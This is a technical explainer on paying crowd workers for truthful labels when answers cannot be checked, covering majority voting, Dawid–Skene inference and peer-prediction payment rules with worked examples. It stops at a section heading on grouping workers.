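# Paying crowd workers for truthful labels when no answer can be checked

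## The labelling problem when no answer can be checked

Crowdsourcing splits a large job into many small tasks and offers them, usually through a website, to a large and changing group of people for small payments. Much of that work is labelling. A worker looks at a photograph, a sentence or a medical scan and picks an answer from a short list, and a company or research group collects the answers, often to train a machine-learning system. ImageNet, an image collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision, has about 14 million labels from some 25,000 workers on the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024). Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, mention collecting hundreds of thousands of labels within a few hours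 at one cent each.

The requester, who buys the labels, often cannot tell a good label from a bad one. Liu and Chen (2016) explain why in *Learning to Incentivize*. Sometimes no correct answer exists, sometimes nobody has it, and sometimes checking costs so much that it defeats the purpose of hiring a crowd. Researchers call this elicitation without verification. Workers also know that their labels can't be checked, and careful work takes time, so the requester has to pay for care that nobody can observe, based only on the labels.

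### Effort, honesty and pay

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe a simple form of the problem in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*. A requester posts tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a picture of cells shows cancer, and does not see the correct label, called the ground truth. A worker first chooses how much effort to make. High effort has an effort cost, c, and leads the worker to the correct answer with probability q, which is above one half. Low effort has no effort cost and is no better than a coin toss. The answer the worker privately reaches is called the signal. The worker then sends the requester a report, which can be the signal or its opposite.

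Write e for the probability that the worker makes the effort and r for the probability that the worker reports honestly. The worker's accuracy p, the probability that the submitted label is correct, works out as

p = 1/2 + (2r − 1) × e × (q − 1/2)

A worker with q = 0.9 who makes an effort on every task and reports honestly has an accuracy of 0.9. If the worker makes an effort on half the tasks, the accuracy is 0.7. If the worker makes an effort on every task but always reports the opposite, it is 0.1.

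Each side has a utility, a number for how well it does:

worker's utility = total pay − c × e × (number of tasks)

requester's utility = F(A) − η × (total pay to all workers)

Here A is the share of tasks that the requester ends up labelling correctly, F turns that share into a value, and η sets how heavily payments count against that value. The details vary between papers. For instance, Liu and Chen let a worker who makes no effort do somewhat better than a coin toss, and measure the requester's gain by the chance that the majority answer is right.

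With a fixed wage per task the outcome is easy to predict. The pay is the same whatever the worker does and effort costs c, so a self-interested worker guesses. Suppose instead that the requester could see accuracy and paid a base amount b plus a bonus level a multiplied by (p − 1/2). The worker's utility per task would then be

b + e × [a × (2r − 1) × (q − 1/2) − c]

and honest effort would be the best choice whenever a is larger than c / (q − 1/2). If effort costs two cents and q is 0.9, a bonus level above five cents is enough. A worker whose best efforts reach only 0.6 needs more than twenty cents for the same trouble. The requester is missing two things here. It cannot see p, so it needs a substitute score, and it knows neither c nor q, so it does not know how high to set a.

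### Crowds that differ and crowds that are unknown

Heterogeneous crowds and unknown crowds pose separate difficulties, though papers often mention the two together. Members of a heterogeneous crowd can differ in skill (how accurate their labels are when they make an effort), in effort cost, or in rationality (how reliably they find and follow the strategy that pays them best). Liu and Chen's basic model gives all workers equal skill and each worker a new effort cost on each task. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, give each worker their own lasting effort cost and let workers miss their best effort level by a small margin. Hu and colleagues simulate workers who always maximise their utility, workers who only tend to choose the better-paid option, and workers who gradually shift towards choices that have paid well.

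"Unknown" describes what the requester knows about the workers, which is separate from how much the workers differ. A requester can face very different workers and still know the distribution of their costs. Liu and Chen analyse this case first, then one where the requester knows only an upper limit on the cost. In Hu and colleagues' main simulations, the payment algorithm starts without knowing the workers' accuracy or cost, but all ten workers have the same cost and the same accuracy with effort, 0.9, so good results there are no evidence that the algorithm works for a mixed crowd.

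### Nash equilibrium

When a worker's pay depends on what other workers report, so does the worker's best choice. To predict behaviour, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each person, where nobody could do better by changing only their own. For example, everybody driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everybody driving on the right.

Peer prediction, the family of rules that score workers against one another, can have several equilibria, which is a serious problem for labelling. In the simplest case, two workers answer yes-or-no questions and each earn a bonus when their answers match. If both make an effort and are 90% accurate, they match 82% of the time. A worker who switches to random guessing matches only 50% of the time, so neither wants to switch as long as 32% of the bonus is worth more to them than avoiding the effort. This is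 a truthful equilibrium, in which no worker gains by abandoning effort and honesty while the others keep to them. But if both workers answer "yes" to everything, they match every time without effort, and neither gains by doing anything else. This uninformative equilibrium pays better than the truthful one.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium considers only one person changing strategy at a time, so an equilibrium can still fail if two workers agree to change together. It also doesn't determine which of several equilibria a crowd will settle into. The Bayesian Nash equilibrium covers cases in which each worker knows their own cost but only the distribution of other workers' costs.

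### Why combining labels is not enough

The obvious response to unreliable workers is to ask several of them the same question and take the most common answer, which is majority voting. Three workers who answer independently, each with accuracy 0.8, produce a correct majority with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so three decent workers are about as good as one very good one. Now suppose they stop trying. Three guessers produce a correct majority 50% of the time, and so would three hundred and one. The losses start early, too. With one guesser among the three the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single careful worker alone, and with two guessers the figure is 65%.

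Majority voting also counts every worker equally. Giving better workers more weight would help, but the requester would need to know who they are, and that seems to require the ground truth. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates without it, for errors in patient records. In their model, each worker has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible true label. They assume that, given the true label, workers make mistakes independently of one another. If there are only two possible answers and a worker is equally reliable on both, the table reduces to a single number, the worker's accuracy p.

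The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm fits this model starting from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each worker's accuracy as the share of tasks on which that worker agrees with the current labels (the maximisation step). It then recalculates the probability of each label, weighting each vote by the worker's estimated accuracy (the expectation step), and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. When there are two possible answers, a vote from a worker of accuracy p multiplies the odds of that answer by p / (1 − p). If one worker at 0.9 gives one answer and two workers at 0.6 give the other, the first vote multiplies the odds by 9 and the other two multiply them the opposite way by only 2.25, so the first worker's answer has an 80% probability of being correct. A guesser's vote multiplies the odds by 1 and changes nothing. A worker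 at 0.1 is as useful as one at 0.9, because the algorithm in effect reverses that worker's answers.

Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", but Ibrahim and colleagues explain that EM may settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters. The method remains a standard tool. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) lists it alongside weighted majority votes and newer models, and *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes using it to merge two language models' labels for a collection of 35,278 code comments.

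Gao and Zhou worked out when Dawid–Skene beats majority voting and when it loses. It wins when a crowd has a few perfect experts and many guessers. If the number of experts is only about the square root of the crowd size, majority voting still gets about 16% of tasks wrong even as the crowd grows, and with fewer experts its accuracy approaches pure chance. Dawid–Skene identifies the experts, and its error shrinks exponentially. It loses when half the workers know a common type of task and the other half know a rare type. Dawid–Skene then gives most of the weight to the workers who know the common type and does badly on the rare tasks, while majority voting handles them adequately.

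Both methods share a larger weakness for the requester. They treat accuracy as a fixed trait of the worker, but in the model above the worker chooses it. Processing the labels better after they are collected gives workers no reason to try harder, and it may hide that they have stopped trying. Hu and colleagues took a set of real crowd labels, replaced some with random ones, and compared the accuracy that EM estimated for the combined labels with the true figure. With enough noise, the estimate was too high by as much as 0.45, on a scale where accuracy runs only from 0.5 to 1. This is probably because workers who agree by luck look accurate, and their votes then pull the estimated labels further towards their own answers.

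### How workers can defeat a payment scheme

A payment scheme has to hold up against at least six kinds of behaviour.

- Skipping effort. The worker guesses and saves the cost c.
- Flipping answers. One worker who reverses every answer does little harm, since EM can turn the answers back. A whole crowd doing so is another matter, because comparisons between workers come out exactly the same as with honest answers. Liu and Chen found that universal misreporting is an equilibrium with the same pay as honesty. Gao and Zhou ran into the same mirror image in estimation, and could rule it out only by assuming that workers are right more than half the time on average.
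- Giving a constant answer. If everybody answers "yes" to 100 tasks, the inference method that Hu and colleagues built to be more cautious than EM puts every worker's accuracy at 102/103, about 99%.
- Coordinating answers. Dong and colleagues define collusion as a group departing from its honest answers because some other set of answers leaves every member better off. The answers need not be constant. Workers who agree to say "yes" to odd-numbered tasks and "no" to even-numbered ones produce labels that look varied and match perfectly.
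- Passing on a language model's answers, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes trying to limit by disabling copy and paste.
- Misleading a requester who learns. If the requester raises the bonus when accuracy falls, a worker can do poor work now to earn more later.

### Reinforcement learning

The last of these arises because a requester who does not know what effort costs has to try out different bonus levels. Reinforcement learning is a general method for learning by trial and error. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action may also change the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function estimates the total future reward from following a policy from a given state, usually with later rewards counting for less. The Q-function does the same for each pair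 of state and action, so a learner with a good Q-function can pick the action with the highest value. It still has to try other actions sometimes, in case its estimates are wrong.

In labelling, the action is the payment, the state is how accurately the workers are currently working, and the reward is the requester's utility for that round. Hu and colleagues track the crowd's average accuracy and set one bonus level for everyone, while Dong and colleagues track each worker separately and set individual payments. In both cases, the requester can't see the state or the part of the reward that depends on accuracy. Both papers estimate these with label inference, so inference errors affect what the algorithm learns. If inference estimates that a crowd of guessers is 90% accurate, the algorithm learns that low pay is enough to get accurate labels. Dong and colleagues therefore also let the requester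 buy extra information about the workers' true effort, for example from a trusted expert.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested these ideas with proofs, simulations, recorded labels and experiments with paid workers, and the results do not always agree. A proof holds for every crowd that meets its assumptions, but real workers may not meet them, perhaps because they cannot calculate their best strategy or because they talk to each other. Simulations can include irrational workers, but the results depend on how the programmer models them. Recorded labels contain real people's mistakes, but those people answered under a different payment scheme, and recalculating their pay does not change their answers. Only experiments with paid workers directly test whether people respond to a rule as the theory predicts, though each one covers a particular platform, kind of task and level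 of pay.

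## Proofs about paying workers for matching their peers

### Output agreement

Under output agreement, the requester compares a worker's answer with that of another worker, picked at random from those who did the same task, and pays a bonus if the two match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used the idea in the 2004 ESP game, in which players earned points for giving a picture the same label.

Suppose that half the correct answers are "yes", and that all workers make an effort and are right 80% of the time. A worker whose signal is "yes" can expect a peer to say "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Reporting "no" would match only 32% of the time, so the worker earns more on average by reporting honestly, as long as the others are honest.

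Honesty is an equilibrium only if, after every possible signal, a peer is more likely to have seen the same thing than anything else. This condition can fail even when most workers are right. Suppose one image in ten is offensive and workers are 80% accurate. Honest workers correctly flag 8% of all images and wrongly flag 18%, so a worker who sees something offensive has probably made a mistake, and a peer has only a 38% chance of flagging the same image. The worker therefore earns more on average by calling it harmless. Liu and Chen avoid this problem because workers in their model decide whether to reverse their answers regardless of which answer they saw.

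Liu and Chen also worked out what effort costs the requester. If workers have accuracy P_H with effort and P_L without it, and no worker's effort cost is above c_max, everybody makes the effort once the bonus reaches

c_max / [(2P_H − 1) × (P_H − P_L)]

Suppose workers are right 90% of the time when they make an effort and 50% of the time when they guess, and effort costs them at most two cents per task. The bonus for matching a peer must then be 6.25 cents to make effort worthwhile on every task. Careful workers match each other 82% of the time, so the requester pays about 5.1 cents per label. With a smaller bonus, workers make an effort only on tasks that cost them less than some threshold. Once the group is large enough, the requester can pay less for the same effort by comparing each worker with the majority of the others instead of with one random peer.

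Workers can defeat these incentives by all giving the same answer to every question. If everyone says "yes", each worker collects the full 6.25 cents, while a careful worker in an honest crowd keeps about 3.1 cents after subtracting the cost of effort. Raising the bonus widens the gap, because careful workers collect only 82% of any increase, while workers who all say "yes" collect all of it.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) recounts two older theorems that show how hard it is to avoid uninformative equilibria, in which workers' reports reveal nothing about the task. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved that every peer-prediction rule has one. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved that, with two workers and a single yes-or-no task, any rule that uses only the workers' reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative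 equilibrium that pays more. A requester who wants honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium therefore needs more workers, more tasks, or more questions per task.

### Scoring a report as a prediction

The method that gave peer prediction its name addressed the problem of rare signals but not that of constant answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) described it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with online product ratings in mind. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be happy, so paying for agreement would discourage the bad review. Their rule treats each report as a prediction about a peer's report and pays according to how accurate the prediction is.

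The payment uses a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what then happened. Under such a rule, honest probabilities earn more on average than any others. One example pays the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The worker reports only a signal, not a probability. The requester calculates how likely each peer report is given that signal, and the rule scores this forecast against the peer's actual report.

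Miller and colleagues give an example with two kinds of product, good and bad, which are equally common. A good product produces a favourable signal 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. After a favourable signal, the probability that a peer also gets one is 0.71. After an unfavourable signal it is 0.54. Under output agreement, a worker with an unfavourable signal would therefore report a favourable one. Under the logarithmic rule, that worker's expected scores are

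honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

The false report does worse because it stands for an overconfident forecast. The scores are negative, but the requester can add a constant to them and multiply them by any positive number without changing which report is best.

The multiplier may have to be large. In the same example, a worker who looks at the product and reports honestly scores −0.632 on average, and one who reports "favourable" without looking scores −0.656. If looking costs the worker two cents, the requester must pay more than 80 cents per point to make it worthwhile. If everybody reports "favourable" without looking, they all score ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is much higher than the honest average. This is also an equilibrium, because no worker gains by being the only one to change.

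The requester also has to know how common each kind of product is and how often each kind produces each signal, and the workers have to hold the same beliefs. A rating site with a long history can meet these conditions more easily than a requester facing an unknown crowd.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not need this knowledge. It asks each person for their answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the crowd predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do, so a person's honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Researchers have used the method for medical diagnoses and political forecasts, according to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* web page.

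Under Prelec's rule, the equilibrium in which everyone answers honestly pays workers the most. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the proof needs the number of people answering each question to grow without limit, which is expensive because a requester pays for every label. A later version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works for small groups, but workers can earn its highest possible reward by always giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking people for predictions is awkward and that people reason badly about probabilities.

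### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask workers only for labels, but give each worker several tasks. With a single task, two careful workers who agree look the same as two workers who always say "yes". With several tasks, careful workers' labels match more often when they are for the same task than when they are for different tasks, while the labels of workers who always say "yes" match equally often in both cases.

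The rule compares a worker with a peer on a task they share. The worker gets a point if the two answers match. The requester then subtracts an estimate of how often the pair would match by chance, which it takes from other tasks that the two workers do not share. If the worker said "yes" on a fraction f of those other tasks and the peer said "yes" on a fraction g of theirs, then

score = (1 if the answers match, otherwise 0) − [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

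and the payment is the score multiplied by a bonus level. The other tasks have to be different ones for each worker, because answers to the same task would be correlated and the estimate would no longer measure chance.

For a batch where half the true answers are "yes" and careful workers have an accuracy of 0.8, the average scores are as follows.

| What both workers do | Agreement on the shared task | Agreement expected by chance | Score |
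|---|---|---|---|
| Make an effort and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Make an effort and reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "yes" to odd-numbered tasks, "no" to even-numbered ones | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For two honest workers with accuracies p and q, and a share h of tasks where the truth is "yes", the average score comes to

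2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × h × (1 − h)

(Dasgupta and Ghosh's closed form for equal accuracies omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their argument.) The score rises linearly with the worker's own accuracy, provided the peer is better than a coin toss. This is most of the proof that honest effort is an equilibrium. Any way of using a signal is a mixture of four strategies, which are to report it, reverse it, always say "yes" or always say "no". Against an honest peer in the example, these earn 0.18, −0.18, 0 and 0. A mixture can't earn more than the best strategy in it, so the worker does best by making the effort and reporting honestly, as long as the bonus is high enough to compensate for the effort.

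Dasgupta and Ghosh then proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty if workers can't tell tasks apart before doing them. This is true even when workers differ in their best accuracy or choose their strategies at random. Everyone guessing and everyone answering "yes" are still equilibria, but they now pay nothing. Everyone reversing their answers pays the same as honesty, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it too unnatural and risky to worry about. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2017) found the same equilibria for workers whose effort cost varies from task to task. These workers make an effort whenever the cost is below a threshold that depends on the bonus level.

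The theorem guarantees that some bonus level is high enough, but that level may be expensive. If effort costs two cents, the balanced batch needs a bonus level of about 11 cents. If only 5% of the true answers are "yes", the average honest score falls to 0.034 and the bonus level has to rise to about 58 cents. Scores can also be as low as −1, and few workers would accept a job that might leave them owing money. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. At a bonus level of 58 cents, this adds 58 cents per task to everyone's pay, including guessers', to preserve a two-cent incentive.

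Something similar applies to their result on trusted workers. Suppose a few workers, such as teaching assistants in a grading scheme, always report honestly with better than even accuracy. Then it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone else to guess, however few trusted workers there are and even if the requester doesn't know who they are. A guesser earns nothing from any peer, while a careful worker earns something when the peer is a trusted worker. But if trusted workers with an accuracy of 0.8 make up 1% of the peers, a lone careful worker in a crowd of guessers expects only 0.0018 points per task. If the effort costs that worker two cents per task, it is worthwhile only if the bonus level is above $11 per point.

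### Why task numbers and peers must be random

Workers who say "yes" to odd-numbered tasks and "no" to even-numbered ones earn 0.5 without doing the work, nearly three times what honest workers earn. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that workers can't tell tasks apart in advance. The requester can defend against this strategy through the way it hands out the tasks.

Shnayder and colleagues have the requester shuffle the tasks separately for each worker, so one worker's task 7 might be the peer's task 12. If both workers say "yes" to odd-numbered tasks and "no" to even-numbered ones, they now agree only half the time, because a task that is odd for one is equally likely to be odd or even for the other. That is the agreement expected by chance, so their score drops from 0.5 to 0. Shnayder and colleagues also proved, more generally, that with independently shuffled orders,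 a worker who changes strategy from task to task earns the same on average as one who applies the average of those strategies, here a coin toss, to every task.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof needs two further conditions. First, the requester must balance the two ways each answer affects a worker's pay, as an answer on a shared task and as part of the chance estimate for other tasks. If an answer counted towards agreement but hardly ever towards the chance estimate, the worker could give the popular answer on that task. Second, workers must not be able to spot the tasks on which their peers will be worse than usual, since they could put less effort into those. Dasgupta and Ghosh meet both conditions by shuffling the workers and assigning tasks in blocks, so that each worker shares only one task with the peer used to score it. This works if the batch has at least as many tasks as the square of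 the number each worker does. Workers who label 20 images each would need a batch of at least 400.

Shuffling the tasks hides their numbers but not their content. Shnayder and colleagues mention workers who judge an essay by its length, or an image by the colour of its top-left pixel. If half the images have a dark corner and all the workers say "yes" to those, they agree every time on shared tasks and half the time by chance, so they again score 0.5 points, whatever order the images come in. The same problem arises when workers all paste in answers from one language model. The theory can rule this out only by assuming that honest effort on the intended question earns more than the highest score available from any other feature of the task. In the balanced example, a shared cue scores higher than honest effort when workers agree on it more than 68% of the time.

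### More than two labels

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof covers yes-or-no tasks. With more than two labels, paying for exact matches minus chance matches still works when the labels are so distinct that if one worker sees a label, a peer is less likely than usual to report any of the others. Shnayder and colleagues showed that it can fail when some labels resemble each other. For example, workers labeling photographs of apes, monkeys and leopards might often confuse the first two. The table below gives invented probabilities for each pair of signals when two workers look at the same photograph.

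| | Peer sees ape | Peer sees monkey | Peer sees leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker sees ape | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Worker sees monkey | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Worker sees leopard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Honest workers match on the same photograph with probability 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.36 = 0.70 and on different photographs with probability 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34. Their score is the difference, 0.36. If they agree to call every monkey an ape, the probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.52 and their score to 0.40, so they earn more by dropping a distinction the requester wanted.

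Shnayder and colleagues proposed a rule, correlated agreement, that counts "ape" and "monkey" as a match. The requester compares how often two workers give a pair of labels on the same task with how often they would give it on different tasks. If the pair is more common on the same task, it counts as a match and earns a point. The requester then subtracts a point if the workers' answers on two different tasks match by the same test. In the example, honest workers now score 0.92 − 0.52 = 0.40. Calling every monkey an ape also scores 0.40, so workers no longer gain by doing it.

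A pair's excess is its same-task probability minus its different-task probability. A worker's average score is a sum of excesses, and the workers' strategies determine which ones are included. When workers are honest, the sum includes every positive excess and no negative one, so no other strategies can produce a higher average score. If a worker ignores the task, the excesses cancel out and the average score is zero, because each row and column of the table of excesses adds up to zero.

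Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the task pays strictly less. It is weaker than what they call strong truthfulness, under which honesty pays strictly more than every alternative except all workers swapping the labels in the same way. Correlated agreement gives workers no reason to lie about apes and monkeys, but it also gives them no reason to tell the two apart once they have looked. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates the exact condition for honesty to be strictly best for a worker with an honest peer. No two labels can match exactly the same set of labels. Ape and monkey fail this condition because both match only ape and monkey. Grades on a five-point scale usually meet it, because a one matches ones and twos while a two matches ones, twos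 and threes.

Shnayder and colleagues proved that for signals with the pattern of probabilities in the ape example, no table of points makes honesty strictly best, even if the requester knows every probability exactly.

To see which case is common in practice, the paper examines 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another's work, on 104 questions. Labels were distinct enough for the exact-match rule on about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none of those with four or five. Correlated agreement made honesty strictly best on roughly half of all questions, leaving aside some unusual relabellings. These figures assume that the students' grades were close to what they really thought, which is what such a rule is meant to bring about.

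If the requester doesn't know in advance which labels go together, it can estimate the matches from the reports. It splits the tasks into two halves and uses each half to decide the matches for the other, so that no answer affects the table that scores it. With enough tasks, no strategy earns noticeably more than honesty. The number of tasks the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of labels, so going from two labels to five multiplies it by about sixteen. Correlated agreement also tolerates workers of different skill, as long as the same pairs of labels match for every two workers. Workers with different error patterns can break that condition, and they need other rules.

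### Workers who see more than they can report

All of these proofs assume that a worker's signal is one of the labels on offer. But workers may see an image that is somewhat offensive or an essay that is nearly good enough, and must still choose a label. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model the signal as a number on a continuous scale. The requester announces a threshold, and workers should report "high" if their signal is above it. In their main example, each signal is the sum of a part that all workers share and a part that is private to the worker, both drawn from a standard bell curve.

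Under output agreement, a threshold of 0 is an equilibrium but a threshold of 0.1 is not. With a threshold of 0.1, a worker with a signal of 0.11 is supposed to report "high", but believes a peer will be above the threshold with a probability of only 0.48, so the worker is better off reporting "low". If workers near the threshold switch, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and the same reasoning applies to workers just above 0.13. The threshold keeps rising until everybody reports "low". A threshold slightly below 0 falls instead, towards everybody reporting "high". The older model, with only two signals, does not show this, because on average a worker above 0.1 believes a peer is above it too with a probability of 0.64.

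The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule does better. A worker whose signal is at the 0.1 threshold still thinks a peer's signal is more likely to be below it, but compares this with the usual rate. The probability that a peer's signal is above 0.1 is 0.484 given the worker's own signal and 0.472 in general, so "high" is the better report, both for this worker and for those slightly below the threshold. The threshold therefore slides down to 0 and stays there. Frongillo and colleagues also found that, under fairly general conditions, uninformative reporting is unstable and workers settle on a useful threshold. But often only one such threshold exists, and it depends on how the signals are distributed. A requester who wants workers to flag only the worst 5% of images can announce that standard, but the payments will pull workers towards a different one.

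They found similar limits for correlated agreement. To address these, they suggest asking workers for finer labels, such as low, medium and high, paying for those by correlated agreement, and letting the requester convert them into two categories afterwards. In the bell-curve model, this gives the requester more stable thresholds to choose from.

### Workers who care about more than average pay

The guarantees also concern average scores, so they apply only to workers who care solely about their average pay. A platform that gives a bonus to anyone above a cut-off, or bars anyone with a negative score, changes workers' incentives. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a stricter standard, under which an honest worker should have at least as good a chance as a dishonest one of reaching any possible cut-off. Honesty is then best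 for anybody who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk. They found that output agreement, correlated agreement and the peer truth serum all fail this standard without strong assumptions about the signals.

Two tasks are enough to show the problem for correlated agreement. Suppose a worker and an honest peer both answer two yes-or-no tasks, and each task serves once as the shared task and once as the source of the chance estimate. With balanced labels and accuracies of 0.8, an honest worker's average score over the two tasks is 1 with probability 0.23, 0 with probability 0.72 and −1 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 0.18, as before. A worker who answers "yes" twice always scores exactly 0, because the chance estimate on one task subtracts any point gained for agreement on the other. Answering "yes" twice is therefore the better strategy for a worker who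 mainly wants to avoid a negative score.

The peer truth serum has the opposite problem, because it can tempt workers to report rare labels. It pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the label is, so matching on the rarest label pays most. Always reporting that label lowers the average score but raises the chance of the top score, which would appeal to a worker chasing a large prize.

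One repair is to pay by lottery. The requester rescales the score to a number between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of winning a fixed prize. With only two outcomes, all workers want the highest probability of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for raters who dislike risk. The lottery adds noise, however. In the two-task example, an honest worker would win with a probability of 0.59 and a constant one with 0.50, so a requester would need many such lotteries to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by dividing the tasks into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

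For yes-or-no tasks, the paper also proposes a rule called enforced agreement. The requester decides beforehand how many "yes" answers each worker's batch should contain. If a worker gives too many, the requester changes randomly chosen ones to "no", or the reverse if there are too few, and then pays by plain output agreement. A worker who says "yes" to every task in a balanced batch of ten has five answers flipped and matches an honest peer half the time. A careful worker has about one answer flipped and still matches about 64% of the time. In most of the simulated settings with two labels, enforced agreement distinguished effort from guessing better than the other rules that meet the stricter standard. With three or more labels it no longer meets the standard, though honesty still gives the highest average score.

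### How large a colluding group must be

The theorems that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium compare it with what the whole crowd might do, but real collusion usually involves a few friends or a chat group. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many workers must collude to profit under the rule of Miller and colleagues when each worker's score is averaged over comparisons with all the others.

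In one example there are 100 workers, and two-thirds of signals are "high". When one worker's signal is "high", another's is also "high" with probability 0.8, and when it is "low", the other's is also "low" with probability 0.6. Payments follow a quadratic scoring rule. If everyone is honest, each worker earns 0.627 on average. Workers who collude by always reporting "high" earn 0.92 when scored against each other and an average of 0.52 when scored against an honest worker. With at least 28 colluders, each earns more on average than they would if everyone were honest.

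Han and colleagues also consider more cautious workers, who join only if the plan leaves them no worse off whatever their signal. A member with a "low" signal loses most by saying "high", and the group then needs 45 members. Both figures would be lower if they included the effort that colluders save. The model also assumes that the group agrees on its plan before seeing the tasks and cannot confer afterwards.

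Colluders who always give the same answer earn nothing from anybody under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. But if they base their answers on a visible cue that splits the tasks in half and is unrelated to the true label, such as the top-left pixel, they earn 0.5 points from one another and nothing from honest workers. With 100 workers and accuracies of 0.8, 37 colluders are enough to beat the honest score of 0.18, or fewer if honest labeling takes a lot of effort. A requester using either rule can therefore tolerate a small group of colluders, but workers recruited through a single online forum could exceed these numbers.

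### Rewards and penalties around a majority vote

Many platforms take the majority answer as correct, reward the workers who gave it and penalise the rest. Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, ask when this can work. Workers on the majority side share a reward pool equally, workers on the other side share a penalty pool, and a tie brings no reward or penalty. Each worker either does the task and reports what they observe, or skips it and gives whichever answer is more common in general. The requester adjusts the ratio of the reward pool to the penalty pool.

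The ratio has to satisfy two conditions. Honest work must pay at least as well as skipping, and it must pay at least as much as it costs, or workers will leave. The first condition is

ratio × (reward advantage of honest workers) ≥ (penalty disadvantage of honest workers) + (extra effort cost ÷ penalty pool)

where both the advantage and the disadvantage are averages per worker and can be negative. If honest workers collect more of the reward than skippers do, a larger reward helps. If they collect less, a larger reward favours the skippers, and the condition sets a ceiling on the ratio. The second condition always sets a floor, and the floor may be higher than the ceiling.

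Chen and Golab give an example of each situation. With five workers, two of them skipping, 15% errors and balanced labels, their reference ratio already works. With ten workers, four skipping, 10% errors and 30% of true answers "yes", the reference ratio fails but a different one works. With eleven workers, five skipping, 45% errors and balanced labels, no ratio works. The five skippers all give the same answer, which becomes the majority answer unless all six careful workers give the opposite one. Skippers are therefore in the majority about 98% of the time and careful workers only about 52%, so a larger reward favours the skippers, and the upper limit on the ratio is below the lower limit.

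These results cover only this payment rule, so another kind of payment might succeed where it fails. The analysis also assumes that workers who skip the task are always a minority, and it leaves out collusion. If every worker skips the task and gives the usual answer, they all agree and share the reward, as under output agreement.

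## Proofs about crowds whose workers differ

The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, which pays for agreement beyond chance, allows workers to differ in accuracy as long as each is more accurate than a coin toss. With three or more labels, though, careful workers can make different kinds of errors, and paying for agreement can then penalize honest work. Suppose a lenient and a strict grader mark essays as weak, fair or good, and a third of the essays deserve each grade.

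| True quality | Lenient grader's mark | Strict grader's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Fair | Weak |
| Fair | Good | Weak |
| Good | Good | Fair |

The graders never agree about the same essay. On different essays they agree one time in nine, because each of them marks a third of the essays "fair". Each grader therefore scores −0.11 on average for honest work, and could score 0 by marking every essay "weak" without reading any.

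Each grader's marks still predict the other's. Correlated agreement counts two labels as a match if they occur together more often than by chance, so it could match the lenient grader's "fair" with the strict grader's "weak", and the lenient "good" with the strict "fair". Honest work would then score 0.22. But two strict graders would need a different table of matches, in which "fair" matches "fair", and the version that Shnayder and colleagues analysed uses one table for the whole crowd.

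### Grouping workers by how they report

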